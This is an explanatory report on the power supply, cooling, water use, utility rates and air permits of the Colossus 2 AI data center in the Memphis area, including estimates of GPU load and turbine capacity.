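In most of the United States, a private utility must justify a new rate to a state commission, and consumer groups can examine its figures and question its witnesses. TVA's board sets the utility's rates itself, so it acts as both the head of the utility and its regulator.

At the August 20 meeting, a TVA official showed a single slide about the data-center rate, and the board approved the rate without asking questions, according to WPLN. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy complained the same day that TVA had not defined a data center or disclosed any minimum contract length or exit fee. TVA had also not explained whether the "cost to serve" these customers includes new power plants and upgrades to the wider network, or only the equipment at each site.

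The group opposes rapid data-center growth and wants a moratorium, so it was unlikely to welcome the rate, but its complaint about missing information is strong. Rice may be right that the rate covers the full cost of serving data centers, but nobody can confirm this from an average increase of 10%. The group asked TVA to release the full rate schedule and the cost study behind it, which would settle much of the dispute by showing which costs TVA assigned to data centers and how much growth it assumed.

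TVA also points to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which it signed in July 2026. Under this voluntary Trump administration initiative, large technology companies are supposed to pay for the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, took part in a White House event that month to support the same goal.

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy objects that an organization could sign the pledge without changing its plans. That is a fair objection, because the pledge is voluntary. TVA can bill SpaceXAI only under its rate schedule and their contract, so households are protected only to the extent that those terms protect them. The pledge does let critics hold TVA to a public promise, and TVA had already been moving toward protecting other customers. In early February, Don Moul, then its chief executive,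 said the board would consider how to keep data centers from putting "additional upward rate pressure" on families and other industries.

ThinkTennessee, a nonpartisan research group, has recommended ways to reduce the costs themselves. According to the Nashville Scene, it wants large data centers to pay for the transmission and distribution equipment they need, reduce their demand during peaks and generate some of their own power. Colossus 2 already does much of this, at least on paper. ThinkTennessee also wants TVA to make fuller use of its existing lines before building new ones. In its July report, the group pointed to higher residential bills in counties with data centers. Fuel prices, storms and ordinary maintenance also raise bills, so the increases alone don't prove that data centers caused them.

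### TVA's $1.7 billion deal

In November 2026, TVA promoted a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new large-load tariff. DiGangi reported this five days before Musk announced the Colossus 2 connection, but there is no confirmed link between the deal and SpaceXAI.

The amount doesn't identify the customer either. If it is the total price of the electricity, and TVA charges $66 per megawatt-hour (the earlier illustrative price plus 10%), $1.7 billion would buy a steady gigawatt for about three years, or 200 MW for nearly 15 years, which could suit many other data centers. Until TVA or SpaceXAI confirms the customer, the figure is not good evidence of what Colossus 2 pays or how much grid power it has secured.

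## Does the supply match what Colossus 2 needs?

The gas turbines at Southaven have probably always produced enough power for the computers running at Colossus 2. They could not have powered a gigawatt of computers in January 2026, when Musk announced that the site had reached that size. The site has more than enough power in December 2026, but most of the temporary turbines have to stop in the spring of 2027, while SpaceXAI is still adding buildings. After that, whether the site has enough power depends mainly on how much electricity TVA delivers.

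SpaceXAI has not published meter readings, so outsiders have to estimate the load from the number of GPUs or the size of the cooling equipment.

### From GPUs to megawatts

*Colossus 2* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, quotes chip counts and power figures for each stage of the project from SpaceX's prospectus. The first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and drew about 210 MW. The second had 110,000 of the newer GB300s and drew 220 MW. The next phase was to add at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 MW.

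Dividing power by the number of chips gives about 1.9 kilowatts (kW) for each GB200 and 2 kW for each GB300. These figures include a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. A full rack holds 72 GPUs, so it would draw 137 to 144 kW. That is consistent with Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which puts such a rack at over 100 kW.

The servers also need network switches and management computers outside the racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for these, so the calculation is:

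IT load = number of GPUs × server power per GPU × 1.14

Multiplying the result by PUE gives the load of the whole facility. SpaceXAI has not published a PUE for Colossus 2. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These are peak values, for the hours when cooling demand is highest. A new data center with liquid-cooled chips may have a PUE below 1.4, so the table also shows an efficient range of 1.10 to 1.15.

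| GPUs | Stage | IT load | Facility load at PUE 1.10–1.15 | Facility load at PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | First cluster, January 2026 | 239 MW | 260–280 MW | 340 MW |
| 220,000 | April 2026 | 490 MW | 540–560 MW | 690 MW |
| 440,000 | June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,040–1,090 MW | 1,320 MW |
| 550,000 | Cleanview's count | 1,243 MW | 1,370–1,430 MW | 1,740 MW |

The dates and the first three IT loads are Epoch AI's. For the bottom row, the calculation uses 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s.

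Cleanview's count of roughly 550,000 GPUs, published in a profile based on satellite images from mid-May 2026, was probably the planned total rather than the number running. xAI was already advertising 550,000 chips in January, and the stages in the prospectus add up to only 440,000. The turbines on site in mid-May had an expected output of 1,387 MW, which would have left almost no spare capacity with 550,000 chips at full power, even with very efficient cooling.

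Measured AI's estimate of 700 MW for the computing equipment at Tulane Road and Macrohardrr looks too low for the same number of chips. That is about 1.3 kW per GPU, or 92 kW per rack. At the prospectus's rates, 700 MW would power about 325,000 GPUs. The estimate could still be close to what the two buildings draw on an ordinary day, because data centers rarely run at their maximum.

### How Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images

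Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and equipment that removes hundreds of megawatts of heat is too big to hide. Epoch AI buys satellite images, identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units. It also measures the number and diameter of their fans and the space each unit takes up. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products turns these measurements into cooling capacity:

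IT load = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is slightly more than 1, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a data center's true cooling capacity. In other checks, its results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment causes much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers, which Colossus 2 also has, for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

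Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT load to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For 946 MW, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW.

Epoch AI bases its 946 MW estimate for Colossus 2 on the company's own figures, adding the prospectus's 210, 220 and 400 MW and multiplying by 1.14. It uses the satellite images to date each stage and check that the equipment was there. In June, it calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT load and the turbines about 900 MW. These are 5% to 10% below 946 MW, well within the method's error, so they support the company's numbers without confirming them exactly.

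Epoch AI also assumes that "compute power" in the prospectus means the servers alone. If SpaceX meant all the IT equipment, the 14% is already included and the load is 830 MW.

### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Earthjustice, an environmental law group, quotes the post in a notice of its intent to sue xAI over the turbines.

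By then, the state's inventory listed 27 turbines at Southaven with a nameplate capacity of 576 MW and an expected output of 505 MW. Cold January air might have raised their output slightly. But a gigawatt of computers needs at least 1,100 MW at a PUE of 1.10, and the site had no significant grid supply. Batteries could have added power briefly, but the turbines would have had to recharge them.

The turbines had plenty of capacity for the first cluster, which needed 260 to 340 MW, little more than half to two-thirds of their expected output.

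Thermal images support the lower load. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that drone footage from late January showed 15 of the 27 turbines running. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of them since at least November. The footage does not show the exact load, because the models differ in size and a hot turbine may not be at full power. The 15 running turbines could produce about 204 MW if they were the smallest on site, or about 349 MW if they were the largest. The estimated load of the first cluster is within that range, and a gigawatt is far above it.

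Cooling also limited the site. Within days of Musk's post, Epoch AI said the building had about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The full story, reposted by 3DTested, says this was not enough to run 550,000 GPUs at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

Adding Colossus 1 does not make the claim true. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put that site at about 300 MW, so the two sites together would have totaled little more than half a gigawatt in January.

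Colossus 2 was planned as a gigawatt data center but had not reached that size in January. At the rates in the prospectus, the servers for the planned 550,000 GPUs would draw about 1,090 MW. xAI had installed only a fraction of those GPUs, and neither the turbines nor the cooling could have supported all of them. The company's prospectus later listed the first cluster at 210 MW.

Colossus 2 probably passed a gigawatt of facility load at full power by mid-June 2026. That is later than the February date forecast in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), but still very fast. The site's computers alone were still below a gigawatt in November, at 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). First in that ranking, at 1,037 MW, is a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, but the difference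 is too small to be sure which is larger.

All these figures describe how much power the equipment can draw. Epoch AI says data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate and a PUE of 1.10 to 1.15, Colossus 2 would average about 620 to 870 MW, even with all 440,000 GPUs installed.

### Supply and demand in December 2026

The temporary fleet's expected output peaked at 1,702 MW in July, then fell to 1,429 MW in August when 11 turbines totaling 273 MW stopped. The eight permanent PE6000s provide a total of 400 MW if all of them are in regular service. Tom's Hardware reported in early November that the company was using them.

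That makes about 1,830 MW of gas power, not counting any power from TVA. Heat does not reduce the turbines' output in December, but some are always under repair. With 10% of the capacity out of service, about 1,650 MW remains. Epoch AI's latest estimate of the computing equipment implies a facility load of 1,040 to 1,320 MW, so the gas turbines alone should have at least 300 MW to spare.

The new buildings could use up that margin quickly. Epoch AI projects that a third building, probably Minihard, will raise the IT load to 1,531 MW by late February 2027. The facility would then need about 1,680 to 1,760 MW at a PUE of 1.10 to 1.15, or 2,140 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

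Epoch AI made that projection in August, before SpaceXAI announced two more data centers across the state line, called Gun Range and Spam. Musk wrote that Gun Range was on track to be running by the end of November and Spam in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). A building can open with only a small share of its GPUs, so these dates are weak evidence of how soon the load will rise.

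The two TM2500s and 14 SMT-130s are due to retire by the end of December, removing another 232 MW. Without TVA power or additional permanent turbines, the site would then have about 1,600 MW of gas power. That is enough for the first two buildings but not for the projected load in February. The November grid connection therefore came only a few months before SpaceXAI was likely to need it.

TVA has not confirmed how much power the connection adds. If nearly all the gas turbines were working, even 200 MW would cover the projected February load at an efficient PUE. At a PUE of 1.4, SpaceXAI would need about 550 MW from TVA.

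### The spring 2027 retirements

The last temporary turbine does not have to stop until July 14, 2027, but most of the capacity will go well before then. The inventory that the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality attached to its July order gives a retirement date for each machine. Adding up the expected output of those that remain gives this timetable:

| Date | Temporary turbines still allowed | With the eight PE6000s | With all 41 permanent turbines |
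|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2026 | 1,429 MW | 1,829 MW | 2,669 MW |
| January 1, 2027 | 1,197 MW | 1,597 MW | 2,437 MW |
| April 1, 2027 | 987 MW | 1,387 MW | 2,227 MW |
| May 9, 2027 | 315 MW | 715 MW | 1,555 MW |
| June 10, 2027 | 270 MW | 670 MW | 1,510 MW |
| July 15, 2027 | 0 MW | 400 MW | 1,240 MW |

The two right-hand columns count the permanent turbines at nameplate capacity, so they are somewhat optimistic. Not all 41 turbines will be ready by the earliest dates, but the column that includes them all shows how much depends on finishing them.

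MZX Tech has to stop running 31 temporary turbines, with an expected output of 882 MW, between March 23 and May 8, 2027. The company brought them in over a similarly short period in spring 2026, and each was allowed about a year. A delay in the permanent plant would therefore start to cause problems in April or May.

The delay is a real possibility because the eight PE6000s are the only permanent turbines known to be in place. The company has until early May to get most of the other 33 turbines running. If none of them were ready on May 9, the site would have 715 MW of gas power, while the first two buildings would need at least 1,040 MW at full power. With the third building complete, the shortage would be about 970 to 1,050 MW, even at an efficient PUE. TVA would then have to supply roughly the full amount that Musk says the connection can deliver.

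Under the order, any temporary turbine that MZX Tech runs past its date loses its treatment as a mobile source and needs a permit like any fixed power plant. The state could grant another extension, as it did for 13 of the SMT-130s. But it justified that extension by saying the SMT-130s could meet the permanent plant's emission limits. The 42 turbines due to stop in 2027 have only water injection, so the same argument would be hard to make for them.

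### After July 2027

The permanent plant will be smaller than the temporary fleet it replaces, while the data center keeps growing.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assume that TVA will supply about 1.2 GW for two of the buildings. The permanent turbines, which have a nameplate capacity of 1.24 GW, would then have to power about 1.3 GW of computing. This leaves a shortfall of about 60 MW if every turbine delivers its full rating, before counting cooling and electrical losses in the data center. The gap could exceed 300 MW once those losses and lower turbine output are included.

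A range of reasonable assumptions gives a similar result:

| | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on gas power | 1,300 MW | 1,300 MW |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Facility load | 1,430 MW | 1,495 MW |
| Loss of turbine output | 5% | 10% |
| Available gas power | 1,178 MW | 1,116 MW |
| Gap | 252 MW | 379 MW |

A 5% loss is a reasonable assumption, because the 17 fixed Titan 130s alone would reduce the permanent plant's output by about that much if they fall as far short of their rating as the temporary SMT-130s are expected to. Hot weather and repairs would reduce it further. If output fell by 12% on a summer afternoon, the gap at a PUE of 1.15 would be about 400 MW.

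The amount of computing that runs on gas power matters more than these details. The permanent plant can support roughly 970 to 1,070 MW of computers under the same assumptions. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings is 946 MW, just below that range. If the turbines powered only those buildings and TVA supplied the rest, there would be almost no gap. The shortage appears because SemiAnalysis leaves 1.3 GW of computing on gas power.

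TVA could instead supply less than the assumed 1.2 GW, since Musk's figure is "almost a gigawatt." If TVA supplied 950 MW, another 250 MW of load would have to move to the turbines, and the total gap would be about 500 to 630 MW.

The gap may well matter less in practice, because the calculation is based on every computer working at full power. At 80% of that, the top of Epoch AI's typical range, the gas-powered part of the site would draw about 1,140 to 1,200 MW on average. The turbines could then fall short by no more than 80 MW, or even have a small surplus. But a large training run can keep most GPUs busy for weeks, and customers expect the capacity they have rented. SpaceXAI would need some way to limit demand when too many users wanted full power at once.

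### What the batteries can cover

Fully charged, the 5.9 GWh of batteries that the company was installing in November could cover a 300 MW shortage for most of a day:

5,900 MWh ÷ 300 MW ≈ 20 hours

After that, the batteries would need recharging, and in the SemiAnalysis scenario the turbines would have no surplus power for it. Even if all 41 turbines produced their full 1,240 MW and the PUE were 1.10, they would still be 190 MW short whenever the computers ran at full power. A 300 MW gap adds up to 216 GWh in a 30-day month, about 37 times what the batteries can store.

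The batteries would be much more useful if the shortage lasted only a few hours, such as on hot afternoons or when customers' demand peaked. They could also recharge from TVA at night if the contract allowed SpaceXAI to draw more power than the grid-powered buildings were using.

Using the battery to cover a regular gas shortage would also interfere with the promise to leave TVA's grid for up to four hours on request. If TVA were supplying 1.2 GW, replacing it for four hours would take 4.8 GWh. Covering a 300 MW gas shortage over those four hours would take another 1.2 GWh. The total of 6 GWh slightly exceeds the battery's capacity of 5.9 GWh, even before losses. TVA could well make its request on a hot afternoon, when the gas shortage would also be at its worst.

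### Ways to close the gap

The simplest solution for SpaceXAI would be to buy more electricity from TVA. In the SemiAnalysis scenario, it would need about 1.45 to 1.6 GW in total, around one and a half times what Musk announced. A 500 kV connection might be able to carry that much, but TVA would also need enough generating capacity, and it has many other data centers waiting.

SpaceXAI could instead add turbines. Seven more PE6000s, rated at 350 MW in total, would cover a 300 MW gap even after a 10% loss of output. One of the 380 MW Doosan turbines would do the same. Either option would need another air permit at Southaven. The July order rules out more mobile turbines, and some of the existing ones may be moved to other sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SpaceX's plans for its other data centers include relocating mobile turbines.

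Those plans also make spare equipment harder to find. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 9 GW of SpaceX data centers coming online but only a little over 8 GW of company-managed power. They write that SpaceX now builds so fast that "the power supply is often identified mid-flight". That approach worked in 2026, when the company could add dozens of trailer-mounted turbines in a few weeks without an air permit. It will be riskier at Southaven once every new turbine needs a permit.

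SpaceXAI could also reduce the load by filling the new buildings more slowly or limiting the power of each GPU. Closing the whole gap this way would mean cutting the gas-powered load by about 18% to 25%. Operators can usually lower a GPU's power limit without slowing it by the same percentage, so the loss of computing might be smaller. Switching off 230 to 330 MW of computers would cost about $2.3 billion to $4 billion a year, based on the estimate that each megawatt earns $10 million to $12 million, so SpaceXAI has a strong reason to pay for more grid power or turbines first.

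## How is Colossus 2 cooled, and how much water does it use?

After the computers, cooling is probably the biggest user of electricity at Colossus 2. Most of the cooling equipment is dry, meaning fans blow outside air past coils full of hot liquid, but some units can probably also evaporate water in hot weather. No meter readings of the site's water use are public. The most detailed outside estimate, about 0.9 million gallons a day, dates from January 2026 and depends heavily on a guess about how often those units evaporate water.

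### From the chip to the outside air

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so computers drawing a gigawatt of power give off about a gigawatt of heat. The cooling system has to move that heat outdoors as fast as the chips produce it.

Air can't carry that much heat out of a dense rack. For the same rise in temperature, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air. In a liquid-cooled data center, the heat takes this route:

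1. A cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside, sits on each chip. The Texas Tribune (2025) describes the liquid in it as usually a mix of water and a chemical coolant.
2. Pumps push the warmed coolant to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to a separate loop of building water. The two liquids never mix, so dirt in the building's pipes can't clog the cold plates.
3. Fans carry away heat from the parts that have no cold plate. At Colossus 1, according to Measured AI, liquid-cooled coils in the back door of each rack catch this warm air before it reaches the room.
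4. The building water flows outdoors to a chiller, a dry cooler or a cooling tower, gives up its heat to the air and returns.

The flow of liquid follows from a simple relation:

heat removed = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

A rack that draws 140 kW and warms its water by 10 °C needs a flow of about 3.3 liters a second, or 53 gallons a minute, but the same liquid recirculates. *From Tokens to Burgers* (Bontigui and Patel, 2026), which estimates Colossus 2's water use, allows 40 gallons per rack and doubles that to account for the pipes. For the 2,769 racks it counts, the total is about 220,000 gallons. xAI has to supply that water only once, so any large, continuing use of water happens outdoors.

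### Electricity or water

Evaporating a gallon of water takes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A site that removed a steady gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation would lose more than 9 million gallons of water a day. It could instead use no water, but cooling would then take more electricity. The table gives rough values for removing 100 MW of heat on a hot day. These are typical of the equipment in general and were not measured in Memphis.

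| Equipment | How it works | Electricity | Water evaporated per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | Fans blow air past coils, as in a car radiator | 2–4 MW | None |
| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor forces heat into the outside air, as in an air conditioner | 25–35 MW | None |
| Water-cooled chiller with a tower | The chiller passes heat to a tower, where some of the water evaporates | 15–20 MW | About 1.1 million gallons |
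| Adiabatic cooler | A dry cooler that wets the incoming air in hot weather | 2–4 MW | Up to 0.9 million gallons |

Dry coolers can't cool water below the temperature of the outside air, so on a 95 °F afternoon the water comes back at 100 °F or more. Chips with cold plates tolerate fairly warm water, so dry coolers can provide much of the cooling. When the water gets too warm, the operator has to add chillers or evaporation. Evaporation works less well in a humid Memphis summer than in a desert.

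A University of Houston case study estimates that a 1.2 GW data center in Abilene, Texas, would use 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons of water a year with water-cooled chillers, but only 0.6 to 1.3 billion with hybrid chillers, which use both water and air.

An engineering professor told the Texas Tribune that air cooling can take up to 40% of an average data center's energy. That would mean a PUE of at least 1.67, which is too high for a new liquid-cooled site. According to a SemiAnalysis guide to cooling systems, cooling typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers. If Colossus 2's computers draw 946 MW, as Epoch AI estimates, cooling would use about 85 to 115 MW at a PUE of 1.15, and 225 to 300 MW at 1.4.

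Prices in Memphis favor using water. The Memphis Flyer, citing the local group Protect Our Aquifer, reports that xAI pays 19 cents per 100 gallons, while regular customers pay 32 cents. At xAI's rate, 1.1 million gallons a day costs less than $1 million a year. If using that water freed even 5 MW for computing all year, the extra computing could earn $50 million to $60 million, based on Cleanview's estimate of AI revenue. Bontigui and Patel want regulators to allow wet chillers because they need less power. Dry equipment, however, needs no large water main or drain, which may have suited xAI because it was in a hurry.

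### The equipment at Colossus 2

The first machines at Tulane Road were air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI has followed the additions in satellite images:

| Date | Equipment outdoors | Computers it can support |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers | about 200 MW |
| January 2026 | More chillers, one array of dry units nearly complete and two under construction | about 350 MW |
| June 2026 | Chillers and dry arrays for the first two buildings | about 850 MW |
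| February 2027 (projected) | Three more arrays | about 1,390 MW |

The September figures work out to about 1.65 MW per chiller. Epoch AI expects 1,531 MW of computers by February, about 140 MW more than the projected cooling capacity, and suggests that mobile coolers could fill the gap.

Epoch AI lists only dry equipment, but Bontigui and Patel count about 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units for 400 MW of computers. Measured AI also describes a mix, though it may be relying on the same research. The type of cooler greatly affects how much water the site uses, but satellite images may not show which type is installed. The two look much alike from above because an adiabatic cooler's wetted pads or spray nozzles are usually on its sides.

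### Water use at the two Memphis sites

xAI expected Colossus 1 to need 1.1 to 1.3 million gallons of water a day, according to Measured AI. The Daily Memphian (2025) reviewed the company's MLGW bills and found that measured use peaked at only about 381,000 gallons a day, between August 3 and September 4, 2025. The newspaper concluded that the site had never approached the projections.

That was out of date within three months. The Memphis Flyer reported that the company bought more than 25 million gallons of water for Colossus 1 in March 2026, or 812,502 gallons a day. This is more than double the previous summer's peak, even though March is much cooler, and the cause is unclear. Protect Our Aquifer expects summer use to be even higher.

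The March figure is plausible for the equipment at Colossus 1, which has evaporative towers alongside air-cooled chillers. Its roughly 300 MW of computers would need about 2.8 million gallons a day if evaporation removed all the heat. The towers were probably removing about a third of the heat.

*XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) quotes MLGW as saying that xAI has asked for up to 3.7 million gallons of water a day for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. This request is the closest thing to an official figure for Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 needs at most 1.3 million gallons a day, that leaves 2.4 million for Colossus 2. In its first two years, Colossus 1 used far less water than xAI had requested for it, so the request is a poor guide to actual use.

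Bontigui and Patel instead work from the heat. They assume 400 MW of computers, a PUE of 1.15 and 70% average use. They also assume that the adiabatic units run wet for 30% of the year, that evaporation removes 70% of the heat during those hours, and that each kilowatt-hour evaporates 0.45 gallons:

400 MW × 1.15 × 0.70 × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.8 billion kWh of heat a year

2.8 billion kWh × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.45 gallons per kWh ≈ 267 million gallons a year

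Another 66 million gallons flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind. The total is 333 million gallons a year, or about 0.9 million a day. (Their headline figure of 346 million adds water used in making the chips.)

The 30% figure is the least well supported. Measured AI says the units switch to evaporation only on the hottest days. If that meant 10% of the year, average use would fall to about 0.3 million gallons a day, and if Epoch AI is right that all the cooling is dry, it would be close to zero. While the units are wet, they would use about 127,000 gallons an hour, or 3 million gallons if they stayed wet for 24 hours, and a utility has to size its wells and pipes for that peak. The site has also added many computers since January, but that raises water use only if the newer arrays can run wet.

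Bontigui and Patel argue that the public worries too much about the data center's water use. They compare Colossus 2's water use to that of about two and a half burger restaurants, whose total is mostly the water farmers use to grow cattle feed. The comparison is fair for the country as a whole but isn't very useful for Memphis, because irrigating alfalfa in the Southwest doesn't affect the city's wells.

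There is no public figure for Macrohardrr. Wittenberg and Willson report that it will rely on municipal drinking water too.

### Water in the turbines

Bontigui and Patel's estimate includes no water for generating power, because simple-cycle turbines have no steam system. But most of the temporary turbines at Southaven inject water to limit NOx, and some of those were already there when the estimate came out.

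MZX Tech has not published how much water the turbines inject, but it can be roughly estimated. At 37% efficiency, a turbine burns about 400 pounds of gas per megawatt-hour. If the water weighs 80% to 100% as much as the gas, the turbine injects 40 to 50 gallons per megawatt-hour. A gigawatt of these turbines running all day would then inject 1 to 1.2 million gallons, more than Colossus 1 bought per day in March. Purifying the water also wastes some. Water use for injection should fall as the temporary turbines are retired.

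Replacing them with grid power moves some of the water use elsewhere. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct water consumption by US data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. It also cites an analysis that found that generating their electricity consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023. Most of TVA's plants are far from Memphis, but its Allen gas plant is in the city and uses MLGW's drinking water for cooling. Jim Gilliland writes on a Memphis policy blog that Allen uses roughly 2.9 million gallons a day.

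### The Memphis Sand aquifer

All of Memphis's drinking water comes from the Memphis Sand aquifer, a thick bed of sand that holds very clean water deep under the city. A layer of clay above it keeps out the shallower groundwater, which is easier to pollute.

Wittenberg and Willson cite a 2023 study by the University of Memphis and MLGW that counted six known and 36 suspected breaches in the clay. Pumping lowers the pressure in the sand around a well, which can draw shallow water down through a nearby breach. Daniel Larsen, an earth scientist at the university, told Wittenberg and Willson that heavier pumping in sensitive areas can cause more water quality problems.

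This is the main reason Protect Our Aquifer objects to industrial withdrawals. Residents founded the group in 2016, when TVA planned to drill its own wells for the Allen plant near an old coal plant's ash ponds, where the ash contains arsenic. In 2019 the group persuaded TVA to buy water from MLGW, whose wells are farther away. TVA says its ash has not affected the aquifer, but Larsen says he and other researchers lack up-to-date independent data on groundwater near the plants and Colossus 1.

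xAI avoided the same fight by buying city water from the start. Measured AI reports that the well field serving Colossus 1 already pumps well over 20 million gallons a day and could pump 30 million. The data center's March use is about 4% of 20 million, and Smart City Memphis points out that xAI isn't even the city's largest water user.

There is little sign that the data centers will run Memphis out of water. In *MLGW on why Memphis’ water future is secure*, published in September 2026, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, wrote that natural recharge and lower local demand allow the system to replenish itself, though he warned against complacency. The contamination argument is stronger. That risk depends on which wells pump harder and how close they are to a breach, so a citywide supply figure doesn't measure it. Protect Our Aquifer also points out that a cooling tower doesn't need some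 of the cleanest drinking water in the country.

### The recycled-water plant

The city already had a substitute in the treated sewage that its T.E. Maxson wastewater plant, next to Colossus 1, releases into the Mississippi River. MLGW had been planning to reuse that water before xAI arrived, and local officials suggested that xAI pay for the project. The company agreed, and in 2024 promised to build the Colossus Water Recycling Plant. The city council sold it 13 acres for $820,000, according to the television station WREG.

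The plant would take up to 13.5 million gallons of treated sewage a day, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025). Bacteria would break down the remaining waste, and membranes would filter the water. Separate pipes would carry it to xAI, TVA's Allen plant and the Nucor steel mill for cooling.

MLGW told Wittenberg and Willson that Colossus 2, a few miles away, will not draw from the plant. Claims that recycling would make Colossus 2 a "net zero water" data center therefore hold only if water saved at TVA and Colossus 1 is counted against the drinking water that Colossus 2 continues to use.

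The savings would also be smaller than the company's figure of about 13 million gallons a day, or 4.75 billion a year, which is close to the plant's full capacity. MLGW's ten largest water customers together use a little over 3 billion gallons a year, according to Smart City Memphis. TVA and Colossus 1 together use about 3.7 million gallons a day, so replacing their supply would save about 1.4 billion gallons a year, plus whatever Nucor uses. The savings would still be several times what Colossus 1 takes from the aquifer.

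### The pause

xAI broke ground in October 2025 and planned to open the plant in fall 2026. In April 2026 the work stopped. The project's engineer, Mark Carroll, said the company was on "an indefinite pause" while it looked for the most efficient way to build, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI’s Memphis Water Treatment Plant ‘on an Indefinite Pause’*. He also said the company had a warehouse full of custom equipment waiting. Musk wrote the next day that Colossus 2 had to be finished and "extremely stable" first.

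McGowen suggested that cost was part of the reason. He said MLGW told xAI at their first meeting that the plant would probably cost $200 million, but xAI thought it could build it for $80 million. He later told the city council that xAI had restructured and brought in an entirely new engineering team, Scientific American reported.

Critics pointed to SpaceX's stock market listing, then two months away. KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, said the company was sacrificing Memphis to prepare for it. The timing fits the critics' account, but Musk's explanation also fits, since either cutting costs or rushing to finish Colossus 2 would have led the company to drop the project.

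The plant was always easy for xAI to drop, because its main value to the company was goodwill and it makes little financial sense for xAI alone. At 19 cents per 100 gallons and the March rate of use, water for Colossus 1 costs less than $600,000 a year. Even if the plant replaced 13 million gallons a day at that price, the savings would take about 22 years to cover $200 million, not counting operating costs.

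The company also had no legal duty to finish the plant. The state permit sets conditions for running it but doesn't require anyone to build it. The terms of the land sale let the city buy the site back for lack of progress only if construction had not begun, and by then the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on construction. The mayor's office told Wittenberg and Willson that the city couldn't force a private development to proceed when it had received no public incentives. The city attorney, Tannera George Gibson, acknowledged to the council that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership."

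Sarah Houston, executive director of Protect Our Aquifer, blames city officials for not getting a contract and for not requiring recycled water at the later data centers. Her criticism is fair, although if the city had demanded a written commitment to the $200 million plant, it might have lost either the plant or the data center. Some council members also felt misled about who would operate the plant, according to the Memphis Flyer.

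Houston told the council that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. That is less than three days of payments under Anthropic's original contract, which SpaceX signed in May, a month after the pause. Lack of money may have played a part in April, but it is now a much weaker excuse for not finishing the plant.

In June, Mayor Paul Young said that SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, had committed to resuming construction of the wastewater-treatment plant by the end of March 2027. *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* (Johnson, 2026) reported that residents wanted the commitment in writing. The company sent a letter in September, and on November 20 city officials confirmed that work will restart in January, according to the Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*. The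 letter is a stronger commitment than a post on X, but it may not be enforceable. The original schedule had about half a year of work left when construction stopped, so even if work restarts on time, the plant is unlikely to open before the second half of 2027.

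## Did the temporary turbines need air permits?

The temporary turbines probably did need air permits. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi ruled that the trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven are not "mobile sources", the category the state had used to exempt them from permits. The judge has not decided whether xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) and its affiliate MZX Tech broke the law, and no public ruling has required any turbine to be shut down.

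### Which permits the law requires

The Clean Air Act leaves most permitting to the states. Each state writes an implementation plan. Once the EPA approves the plan, it becomes federal law as well as state law, and private citizens can sue over many violations in federal court.

Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for almost any new "stationary source" of regulated pollution, however small. The term covers "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits such pollution. A large source also needs a PSD permit. The NAACP claims that the temporary turbines needed both permits and that they violate federal rules on hazardous pollutants.

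The PSD claim depends on counting the turbines together. Emission estimates in the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) work out to about 129 tons of NOx a year for each of the six turbines that arrived that spring. One such turbine is below the 250-ton threshold for a PSD permit, but two together exceed it. According to Scientific American, the lawsuit depends on whether the turbines are counted together. The ordinary construction permit has no such threshold, so the claim about that permit doesn't depend on how the turbines are counted.

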